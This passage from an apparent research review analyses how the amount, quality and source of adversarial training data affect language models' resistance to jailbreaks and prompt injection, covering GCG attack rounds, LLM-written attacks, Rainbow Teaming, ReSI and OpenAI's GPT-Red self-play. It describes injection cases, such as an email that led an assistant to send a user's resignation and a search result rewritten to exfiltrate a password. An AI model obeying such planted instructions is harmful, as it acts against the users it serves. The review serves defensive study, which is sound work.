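Work on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, offers a different case for small datasets. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and cut them to 40,961 by removing near-duplicates. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered each one after reasoning about a written safety policy for that type of request. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the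 most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe responses across four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%. Most of the models scored slightly lower on reasoning tasks after the training, which also led to some refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers added up to 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests to the training set, two of the models answered more harmless borderline prompts (78.1%, up from 68.9%), but their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

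The same team also compared their data with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models. The table shows the average share of safe responses on the four tests.

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
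| STAR-1, 1,000 top-scoring examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue from this that quality can matter more than quantity. The comparison shows that 1,000 carefully selected examples can beat 40,000 from another dataset. Neither STAR-1 set has more than 1,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't test whether adding more of the same quality would help.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between RASA and WildJailbreak comes from how small a difference each experiment could detect. Under the power law for WildJailbreak, cutting the data to a quarter multiplies the ASR by 4^0.40, or about 1.7. If RASA's full set left an ASR of 1%, a quarter of it would leave 1.7%. Liang and colleagues held out 100 requests for testing, so the difference would be less than one request.

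WildJailbreak would also look data-efficient on such a test. Training on half of its 60,000 items gave an ASR of 4.2%, compared with 2.3% for the full set, or about two more successful attacks per 100 prompts. That difference may be negligible for a user who asks once, but not for a service that receives a million jailbreak attempts.

RASA's test was also easy enough that almost any training method got a nearly perfect score, which left little room for extra data to help. Ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter in OLMoE gave 99% to 100% resistance to the trained attack, and so did training a random selection of experts.

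#### Starting models

The models also differed in whether they already refused harmful requests. RASA requires a model that refuses the plain version of a request, so the training only has to extend that refusal to a disguised version. The WildJailbreak experiment started from a base model and removed refusals from the general data, so the model had to learn to refuse at all from the first 2,000 items. This may be why those items produced such a large drop.

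Returns can also appear to diminish when they do not, because some models start out safer than others. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 examples removed a nearly constant share of unsafe responses across five models, 85% from the smallest and about 88% from each of the others. They describe a diminishing return because the safety gain shrank from 54.5 points on the smallest model to 27.7 on the largest, but the larger models were safer to begin with.

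#### How closely the training matches the test

A small safety dataset is more effective when the test prompts resemble its examples. Bianchi and colleagues found this even among plain requests. Models trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests worded as instructions.

In one set of runs for *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, adding more plain prompts to the safety data helped much more against plain requests than against jailbreaks. The safety data contained only plain prompts, and increasing it from 2,000 to 60,000 items cut the attack success rate from 7.5% to 0.6% on plain requests, but only from 64.0% to 57.0% on jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would have overestimated how much the extra data helped.

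The responses in the training examples must also suit the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their 1,000 examples, keeping the number of examples the same, the safety score of the smallest reasoning model dropped from 90.3% to 54.1%. The same change raised the score of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which does not reason before answering, from 93.8% to 97.5%.

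#### The number of attack types

More data can also bring more variety, and the effect of variety is then hard to separate from that of the number of examples. If a typical WildJailbreak jailbreak combines four or five tactics, each of the 500 tactic clusters would appear only four or five times in the smallest training set, which has 500 jailbreaks. Each would appear about 135 times, in many different combinations, among the 15,000 jailbreaks in the set of 60,000 items. The larger sets therefore covered the disguises in the test much more thoroughly.

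Extra FlipAttack samples, by contrast, apply the same disguise to more requests. Liang and colleagues report that average harmlessness, apparently across all three attacks, also stayed about the same when they used less data. That average had plenty of room to rise, since Qwen3 trained on FlipAttack alone gave harmless responses to every FlipAttack prompt but to only 50% of the DeepInception prompts and 18% of the persuasive ones. Training on all three attacks together gave 100% on each, an improvement that more FlipAttack samples apparently could not produce.

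Developers of safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, can build this variety into the way they generate data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a written list of harmful and permissible content to guide the generation of training examples. When a new threat appears, developers can update the list to cover it and generate new examples. The team also used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of examples, and large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. Developers can easily produce more examples this way, but they can't infer from this how much each new batch will improve robustness.

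#### The quality of the responses

Some safety datasets help little at any size. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* added three existing public safety datasets to 300,000 general training examples. The attack success rate fell only from 71.0% to 67.7% on jailbreaks, and it rose from 59.1% to 66.0% on plain requests. The paper suggests that the responses in the datasets were the problem. Two of the datasets contain pairs of responses, one better than the other, but even the better response may be poor, so a model that learns to imitate it will not necessarily learn to refuse.

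Poor responses in the training data could also explain why adding more SafeChain examples helped so little. Using 40 times as many examples removed only 15% of the remaining unsafe responses from the smaller model and 11% from the larger one, whereas WildJailbreak's power law would have predicted about 77%. If many of SafeChain's responses are vague or partly unsafe, models trained on more of them would learn the same faults, and the failure rate would level off well above zero. The STAR-1 results are consistent with this. With the number of examples held at 1,000, replacing the lower-scoring ones with top-scoring ones removed about 60% of the remaining unsafe responses from both models, roughly the same reduction as using ten times as much data with WildJailbreak.

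## Generating new attacks as the model improves

The power law for WildJailbreak applies when developers draw more examples from one fixed collection. The attacks in that collection stay the same while the model improves, so eventually few of them still work. Several research groups have therefore trained models in rounds, generating new attacks against the latest version each time.

### Why a fixed set runs out

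A model learns little from an attack it already resists. Suppose a classifier assigns probability p to the correct label for a text. Under the usual training loss, −log p, the example pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. An attack that cuts p to 10% pushes with a strength of 0.9, while one that leaves p at 99.9% pushes with a strength of 0.001, so it would take 900 of the resisted attacks to push as hard as the successful one.

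Reinforcement learning can stall completely. One common version compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response resists the attack, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If an attack succeeds on each response with probability q, a group of eight responses contains both successes and failures with probability

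1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8.

This is 99% when q is 50%, but only 8% when q is 1% and 0.8% when q is 0.1%. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of training. It tests every prompt beforehand and keeps only those that get both good and bad responses.

A large, varied collection such as WildJailbreak takes a long time to run out of useful examples, but enlarging it is an inefficient way to find attacks that still work. At an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, 49 out of 50 similar jailbreaks already fail, yet the developer still has to generate and train on them. Attacking the current model focuses more of that effort on its remaining weaknesses.

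### A training round, step by step

Howe and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers that sort texts into two categories, because these make it obvious whether an attack has worked. They also tested chat models on harmful requests, but used only classifiers for adversarial training. They built the classifiers from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the newer Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 7 billion). The tasks included detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the less harmful of two chatbot conversations, and checking whether two passwords match. They first fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary examples of its task.

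Their main attack was GCG, the gradient-based search method that *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found slow. Here it added ten tokens to the end of a text and improved them by replacing one at a time. A successful attack on the spam classifier might add unrelated words to the end of a spam email so that the classifier accepts it as legitimate.

Each round of adversarial training has four steps:

1. Draw 200 texts at random from the original training set and run GCG on each one against the current model.
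2. Add all 200 attacked texts to a pool that also holds those from earlier rounds.
3. Put together 1,000 training examples, taking up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean texts.
4. Train the model on them, save a copy, and start the next round with the new model.

From the fifth round on, the pool holds more than 800 attacks, so some have to be left out. The researchers rank the attacks by loss and by recency, average the two ranks, and sample each attack with a weight proportional to

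exp(0.005 × average rank).

Recent attacks and those that still fool the model rank highest. An attack's weight halves about every 140 places down the combined ranking. Each round adds 200 new attacks, so an older attack falls 100 places in the combined ranking relative to the newest if its rank by loss stays the same, which cuts its relative weight by about 39%. Old attacks therefore remain in use, which presumably helps the model retain what it has learned from them, but new ones appear more often.

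The search for attacks also gets longer. Howe and colleagues explain that after several rounds an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeds. They therefore raise the number of GCG steps from 8 towards 64:

steps = 8 + 56 × (round ÷ total rounds).

A model with one billion parameters gets eight rounds. The table shows what the formulas give for it.

| Round | Attacks in the pool | Attacks among the 1,000 training examples | Search steps per attack |
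|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 22 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 29 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 43 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 64 |

### The fall in attack success

On several tasks, the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. With more training, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

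The test was demanding in that, for the early rounds, the researchers ran a new 128-step GCG search against each trained model, twice as long as the longest search in training. WildJailbreak's test instead used jailbreaks that had worked on other models. But every attack in Howe and colleagues' training and test consisted of ten tokens at the end of the text. Five rounds produced only 1,000 attacks, which may have been enough partly because the model had to learn to resist only one kind of attack.

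Between the first round and the fourth, the pool grows from 200 attacks to 800, the adversarial share of the training examples grows from 20% to 80%, the search becomes more than twice as long, and the total amount of adversarial training quadruples. Any of these changes could have lowered the ASR, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of adversarial examples.

The later rounds are a little easier to interpret because the adversarial share stays at 80% from the fourth round on, so a rising share cannot explain improvements after that. Newer attacks, stronger attacks and further training could still explain them. To measure the benefit of new attacks, researchers would need to train a second model for just as long on the same number of attacks, all made against the original model with searches of the same length.

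The schedule also makes models harder to compare. The 12-billion-parameter model trains for five rounds, so in the fifth it trains on attacks from 64-step searches. The smallest model trains for 60 rounds, and its attacks in round five come from searches of about 13 steps. A plot of ASR against rounds therefore compares large and small models that have trained on attacks of different strengths, which matters for the claim that larger models need fewer examples.

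### The cost of a round

Howe and colleagues divide the compute cost of adversarial training into two parts:

C_adv = C_train + C_search.

For training, they use a standard approximation,

C_train ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training examples. Running the model forwards takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes another 4ND.

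If the model has one billion parameters and each of the 1,000 examples has 500 tokens, D is 500,000 and one round of training takes 3 × 10^15 operations. Pretraining a Pythia model of that size on 300 billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, or 600,000 times as many.

Finding the attacks costs more than training on them. Each GCG step runs the model forwards and backwards once, then runs it forwards on 128 candidate substitutions. For a 500-token text that comes to

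(6 + 2 × 128) × N × 500 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 operations.

For 200 texts and 15 steps, the search takes about 3.9 × 10^17 operations, or 130 times as many as the training. With 64 steps, it takes 560 times as many. Real searches can use much less compute, because only the end of the text changes and a program can reuse its calculations for the rest. But even if each step recomputed only the last dozen tokens, the search would use about 3 times as much compute as the training in the first round and 13 times as much in the last.

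A new attack therefore costs over four times as much to find in the last round as in the first. If returns look constant per example, they will diminish when measured per unit of compute. (In their appendix on cost, Howe and colleagues also write that the number of training examples grows from round to round, which conflicts with the constant 1,000 in their description of the algorithm.)

Attacks and adversarial training both still use little compute compared with pretraining. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced its success rate to less than 10%.

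### Having a language model write the attacks

GCG produces strings of odd tokens and needs access to the model's gradients. To find attacks that read like ordinary requests, researchers at Meta and elsewhere had language models write them. In *MART*, an early example, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with about 2,400 prompts written by people, using 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B to follow instructions, then made one copy the attacker and another the target.

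In each round, the attacker writes variations on prompts that worked in the previous round, and the target answers them. Two scoring models rate each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that get unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that score well on both measures become training data for the target, along with their prompts.

The target therefore trains on its own good answers. If it fails on a prompt every time, it gets no example of how to handle that prompt. Few answers passed both thresholds in the first round, so Ge and colleagues temporarily added a safety instruction to the prompts. Good answers ran short again in the last round, when the target's safety had stopped improving much, so they sampled several answers to each prompt. This produced more answers but no new attacks.

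Four rounds of *MART* cut the target's rate of unsafe answers by up to 84.7%, compared with a model that had little safety training, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. The improvement flattened at the end, which could mean that the target had become hard to attack, or only that this attacker could no longer find new attacks. An attacker that imitates its own past successes may well produce only a narrow range of attacks. Later work continued to compare against *MART*, including *MTSA* (2025), which applies repeated rounds of attack to multi-turn conversations.

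*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search for attacks. It uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or violence, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program picks a prompt from one cell, and a language model rewrites it to fit the category and style of another cell. A second language model compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the prompt already in that cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response.

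The program chooses cells with weak prompts more often, so it does not keep refining attacks that already work. It also discards rewrites that are too close to the original. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are high partly because each cell keeps only the best prompt found so far, so they aren't comparable with an attack success rate on a fixed test.

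More searching makes the prompts in the grid more useful for training but does not increase their number, so a developer could use ten times the compute and still have 100 examples. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on such prompts made models more resistant to new rounds of the same search and to other attacks, without reducing their general abilities.

### Old answers as training data

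The responses in a dataset can go out of date, just as the attacks can. Developers often reuse refusals written by an older model, which may be less capable or follow an old policy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fresh responses work better.

Their method starts with harmful requests that a model refuses when they are plain but answers when a jailbreak disguises them. They then train the model to respond to the disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one. This gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. For comparison, they also trained each model on responses from its predecessor, using Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

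The table gives each model's ASR on jailbroken requests from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests; the share of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts it answered; and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Before this training, the three models had ASRs between 68% and 89%.

| Model | ASR, old responses | ASR, fresh responses | Harmless prompts answered, old | Harmless prompts answered, fresh | MMLU, old | MMLU, fresh |
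|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 92.4% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1% | 11.0% | 69.9% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 85.4% |

Training on old responses gave a lower ASR than training on fresh ones for both Gemma models, but a higher ASR for Gemini. In all three cases, the version with the lower ASR also refused more harmless prompts. The two kinds of data may therefore have left the models at different points on the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, with neither clearly better for robustness. MMLU scores were lower with old responses in all three cases, by at most 1.6 points.

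Training on much older responses did clear damage in a related experiment. Irpan and colleagues also trained models not to agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a far weaker model, its MMLU score dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own responses, it scored 89.1%. They suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 2 were not outdated enough to do similar harm in the jailbreak experiment.

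This comparison is about the age of the responses, so it does not measure how quickly a set of attacks loses its value. Howe and colleagues' method of attacking the latest model raises that question.

### Choosing a new training method each round

ReSI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, changes its attacks between rounds and also chooses how to train the model on them. At the start of each round, three attack generators work through the requests in WildJailbreak's training set and try to break the current model. GPT-4o scores the model's responses on a five-point scale, and an attack counts as successful only if the response gets the worst score.

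ReSI then runs short trials, each normally pairing 512 successful attacks from one generator with one of several training methods. The two most promising combinations go on to full training, with all the successful attacks from the chosen generator. If a trained model becomes too cautious or worse at following instructions, the system adjusts the data or settings and tries again. A new version replaces the current model only if it is safer on a validation test and scores no more than three percentage points below the original model on either of the other two measures.

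The validation test normally consists of 128 WildJailbreak requests, but a model with an ASR below 5% fails on at most six of them, which leaves little room to measure improvement. For such models, the system instead uses 50 prompts from H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's written reasoning about safety.

The table shows results for four models from 2025 and 2026. X-Teaming is an attack that ReSI did not use in training. It tries up to ten plans for each of 159 harmful goals, with conversations of up to seven turns that adapt to the model's replies.

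| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak ASR, before | WildJailbreak ASR, after | X-Teaming ASR, before | X-Teaming ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% | 0.45% | 80.50% | 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% | 2.60% | 100.00% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% | 0.70% | 98.74% | 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% | 0.35% | 64.78% | 43.40% |

The mean attack success rate (ASR) under X-Teaming fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues tested four leading models for comparison, and GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest ASR, at 56.69%. When they tried A3, an existing automated method that searches for a good mixture of harmful and harmless training examples, the four models had a mean ASR of about 69%.

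ReSI therefore did more than A3, but the comparison does not show that repeated rounds were the reason. Zheng and colleagues do not report X-Teaming results for each round. Safin-1 had only one round of A3-style fine-tuning and still ended up 15 points below the A3 version. Another method, MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI on Qwen but barely helped DeepSeek. The researchers ran each comparison only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

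For all four models, the process stopped because no candidate in the next round met the requirements. A candidate could fail because it was no safer on the small validation test or because it had lost too much usefulness. X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 43% of its goals, so some attacks remained when the process stopped.

### What larger samples added in ReSI

ReSI can test directly whether more attacks help. If a short trial with 512 attacks gives only a modest gain and many more attacks are available, the system can repeat it with up to 2,048, using the same generator, training method and initial settings. Comparing the two trials would come close to isolating the effect of adding data, but Zheng and colleagues do not report the results of these pairs separately.

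Zheng and colleagues describe one case in detail, from Qwen's second round. A short trial with 1,022 examples brought the ASR to 0% on the WildJailbreak validation requests and 16% on H-CoT. When the system expanded the training set to 4,092 examples, the ASR rose to 2.34% and 26%. Those increases amount to 3 more successes out of 128 and 5 more out of 50, which could easily be chance. The full training run also differed in its number of updates and the composition of its data, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. The results don't suggest that four times the data helped, and they are only weak evidence that the extra data did harm.

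Changing the training method had a larger effect. The expanded model had lost too much of its ability to follow instructions, so ReSI continued training it with reinforcement learning on 1,978 prompts that the model still handled inconsistently. After 20 steps, the ASR was 0% on WildJailbreak and 4% on H-CoT, and the model met the requirements. After 50 steps, the ASRs were 0.78% and 8%, so more training did not help either. The 4% is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers used the H-CoT results to choose the 20-step version.

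The training data also shrank between rounds for two of the models. Qwen's supervised training set fell from 18,579 examples to 4,092. Ministral began with 17,193 supervised examples and 4,488 for reinforcement learning, and its second round used 1,088. A safer model yields fewer successful attacks, which may explain part of the drop, although the system also switched attack generators between rounds. DeepSeek trained on 8,400 examples in each of its three rounds, but its last dataset combined attacks from two generators and reused 1,680 examples from earlier training.

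## Training an attacker and a defender together at frontier scale

As a model gets safer, a fixed attack generator finds fewer successful attacks, which is one reason ReSI's training sets may have shrunk. Developers can respond by training the attacker too. For *MART*, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on its own successful prompts between rounds. OpenAI has since used a much larger budget to train attackers with reinforcement learning (RL).

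An early version targeted the assistant in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the assistant can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacking model proposed an injection, received a simulation of the assistant's reaction, and revised the injection several times before submitting it. One successful injection, placed in an email, made the assistant send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the assistant on such attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after this training.

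In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a more general attacker. This red-teaming model attacks OpenAI's own models so that the company can find their weaknesses before outsiders do. Wallace and colleagues trained it mostly on prompt injections, using self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other at the same time.

### One step of self-play

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a hotel near a conference. One step of training on this task would go as follows:

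1. The training program draws the task and picks a defending model from a group of them.
2. It decides what the attacker may change, usually the output of one tool, and sets the attacker a goal. Here the attacker might have to rewrite one search result so that the assistant sends a password to an outside website.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender. It sees how the defender responds, along with feedback from judge models, and revises its attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
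4. Automatic checks reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, in which case the attacker gets a reward of zero.
5. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it into the search result and the defender continues with the task.
6. The program scores both sides. The attacker earns a reward for getting the password sent, and the defender for ignoring the attack and finding the hotel.
7. RL updates both models.

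The checks in step 4 keep the training realistic. Without them, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things outsiders don't control, such as the user's own instructions, and the defender might learn to distrust those too. Wallace and colleagues let the attacker change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files.

The program discards the drafts from step 3, so a single training example may require many runs of the defender. Finding an attack can therefore take much more compute than training on it, as with the search in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

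Scoring depends on the type of attack. In direct injections, where a user tries to override the developer's instructions, a program can often check the result, for example by looking for a secret PIN in the response. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. A filter rejects any jailbreak that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for a translation or similar change, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

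Academic groups have developed related methods. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns to train, switching after a set number of steps. The defender earns rewards both for resisting harmful requests and for handling benign ones well. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defender against indirect injections, while the attacker is a search procedure that combines and mutates earlier attacks. At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues also used search algorithms to produce their training attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of ordinary adversarial RL, in which a model earns rewards for resisting attacks from people, prompted models or real use. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.)

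### What OpenAI scaled up

Wallace and colleagues scaled up the attacker's search, the compute spent on training it, and the variety of tasks.

One experiment tested the value of search by giving an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series defender. In one condition the attempts were independent, and in the other the attacker saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The attacker succeeded on more tasks when it could learn from earlier attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

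The researchers started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it at the scale of a production RL run. A smaller experiment suggests that longer training makes an attacker better in general. The researchers saved copies of an attacker and a defender throughout a self-play run and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better against almost every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

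To get varied attack scenarios, the researchers adapted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary skills. In each task, they let the attacker edit something the defender would read, such as a web page, email, calendar entry, code file or screenshot. The supply of scenarios can therefore grow with the supply of ordinary training tasks, without anyone writing each scenario by hand.

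In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. After training an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the researchers replayed each successful attack on the other eight, and the attacks did not always work.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness improves when developers scale search, training compute and variety together, but they did not measure how much each contributes to the defender's robustness. Their test of search, for instance, measured how often the attacker won, not how robust a defender became after training on its attacks. A developer with a limited budget cannot tell from these results whether to spend it on longer searches, longer training or more scenarios.

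### A controlled comparison of attackers

One experiment does show how the choice of attacker affects the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model on tasks from IH-Challenge, a dataset in which a low-priority message tries to make a model break a higher-priority instruction. They compared three sources of attacks:

- a fixed model that they prompted to write attacks
- a fixed model that could also query the defender and refine its attacks
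- an attacker that trained by self-play

The defender's average success rate on held-out direct injections rose fastest and ended highest with the self-play attacker. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values.

This comparison is close to the control missing from Howe and colleagues' experiments, because it varies the source of the attacks while the defender starts from the same point. A fixed attacker with query access can already tailor each attack to the latest version of the defender, so the better result with self-play suggests that training the attacker adds a further benefit. A likely reason is that RL needs attacks that sometimes succeed, and a fixed attacker produces fewer of these as the defender improves. During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped when the defender learned to resist one approach, after which the attacker switched to another.

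However, the comparison may overstate the benefit of self-play. Training the attacker takes compute that a fixed attacker does not need, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether the three conditions used the same total compute. The self-play defender could therefore have improved most per step but not per unit of compute.

The test attacks may also have favoured self-play. The paper tests direct injection with six sets of attacks. Four come from trained attackers, and a fifth mixes attacks from trained and fixed attackers. Only the sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from outside OpenAI; its attacks are from an online game in which people attacked each other's prompts. If the comparison used all six sets, the self-play defender had probably trained on more attacks like those in the test.

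### The results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Unlike in the controlled comparison, GPT-Red finished its self-play against other models before it generated injections for GPT-5.6's training, as Wallace and colleagues explain on OpenAI's web page about the project.

The table shows the main results as attack success rates (ASRs). The exact figure for indirect injections comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reports results OpenAI added to its system card in August.

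| Test | Source of the attacks | ASR on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 itself | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections, in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming challenge | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 itself | 3.77% |
| Indirect injections from the original challenge | People | 0% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | A specialised trained attacker | 4.1% |
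| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Attacks that had worked before | 11% to almost 50% |

GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded slightly less often against Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%) than against Sol. The automatic grader recorded one successful human attack, but the researchers read the response and found that the grader was wrong.

#### What the percentages count

The two results for GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines attack success rate (ASR) as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. An ASR of 0.05% therefore means one success in 2,000 queries, not that GPT-Red fails to achieve 99.95% of its goals.

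The difference is larger for indirect injections. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time, though real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed.

The measure also makes it easy to exaggerate the improvement over older models. In the copied challenge, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR of 3.77% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not scenarios, so it cannot be compared directly with the 84%. Wallace and colleagues report that the ASR per attempt did fall with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. They also caution that GPT-Red's lead in this challenge does not make it better than people in every way, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not.

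#### Training on the weaker attacks

GPT-5.6 did much worse on the held-out tests, which Wallace and colleagues designed to be hard. For one test, they ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, they kept one dataset from each domain, such as web search, out of training. They also held out all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software using a range of tools. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on its best.

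Testing on the stronger half of the attacks gives a lower score than testing on a random half would, so the result probably understates how well GPT-5.6 resists typical attacks from GPT-Red. The result is less informative about new kinds of attack, because the weaker and stronger attacks come from the same attacker, and the stronger ones may be more skilful versions of the same ideas.

Some of the measured robustness may also not come from the training. When researchers rank attacks after only a few trials, some land in the stronger half by luck and will usually do worse when tried again. The attacks had also worked on another model, and a new model may resist some of them because it is different.

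### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red

OpenAI has not published a comparison between GPT-5.6 and an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Most of the evidence comes from comparing successive models. On the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, for example, GPT-5.1 failed 94.8% and GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, Wallace and colleagues report that Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

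The OpenAI system card also gives scores on two collections of known injections. One contains injections in connected services such as email, and the other contains stronger attacks in search results and function calls. The table shows these scores as failure rates.

| Model | Connected services | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
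| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Wallace and colleagues used more compute to train each new precursor of GPT-Red and used the precursors' attacks to train successive production models. These production models also differ in their general abilities and in the rest of their training, so differences in robustness across this series can't be attributed to attack compute alone.

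Wallace and colleagues say in their paper that GPT-5.2 was the first model OpenAI trained on attacks from a precursor, but their web page says it was GPT-5.3. The failure rate for connected services dropped from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2, the largest improvement in that column. If the web page is right, this drop happened before OpenAI used any of these attackers, so other changes to a model can produce gains of that size.

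GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5 to multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for versions released in August, also reports jailbreak robustness similar to recent predecessors'. If GPT-5.6 had resisted injections better only because it was more capable, it would probably have improved against jailbreaks too. The training on injections is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement, although OpenAI may have made other changes aimed at injections. The company also describes its jailbreak results as provisional.

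These results don't show how quickly returns diminish. Wallace and colleagues do not say how many of GPT-Red's attacks they used to train GPT-5.6, and they do not plot its ASR against the number of attacks or the compute spent generating them, so nobody can fit a power law like the one for WildJailbreak to their results. The controlled comparison shows that the source of the attacks matters, but not what effect ten times as many attacks from the same source would have.

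### Over-refusal and ordinary abilities

A model could resist injections by becoming less useful. It might ignore everything in an email, including details the user needs, or abandon a task when it reads anything suspicious. The defender's reward for completing the original task discourages both behaviors.

Wallace and colleagues say they tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and designed tests for over-refusal. They found its general abilities unaffected, and they attribute its greater robustness to better resistance to malicious instructions, not to refusing legitimate requests. They give no figures for either set of tests.

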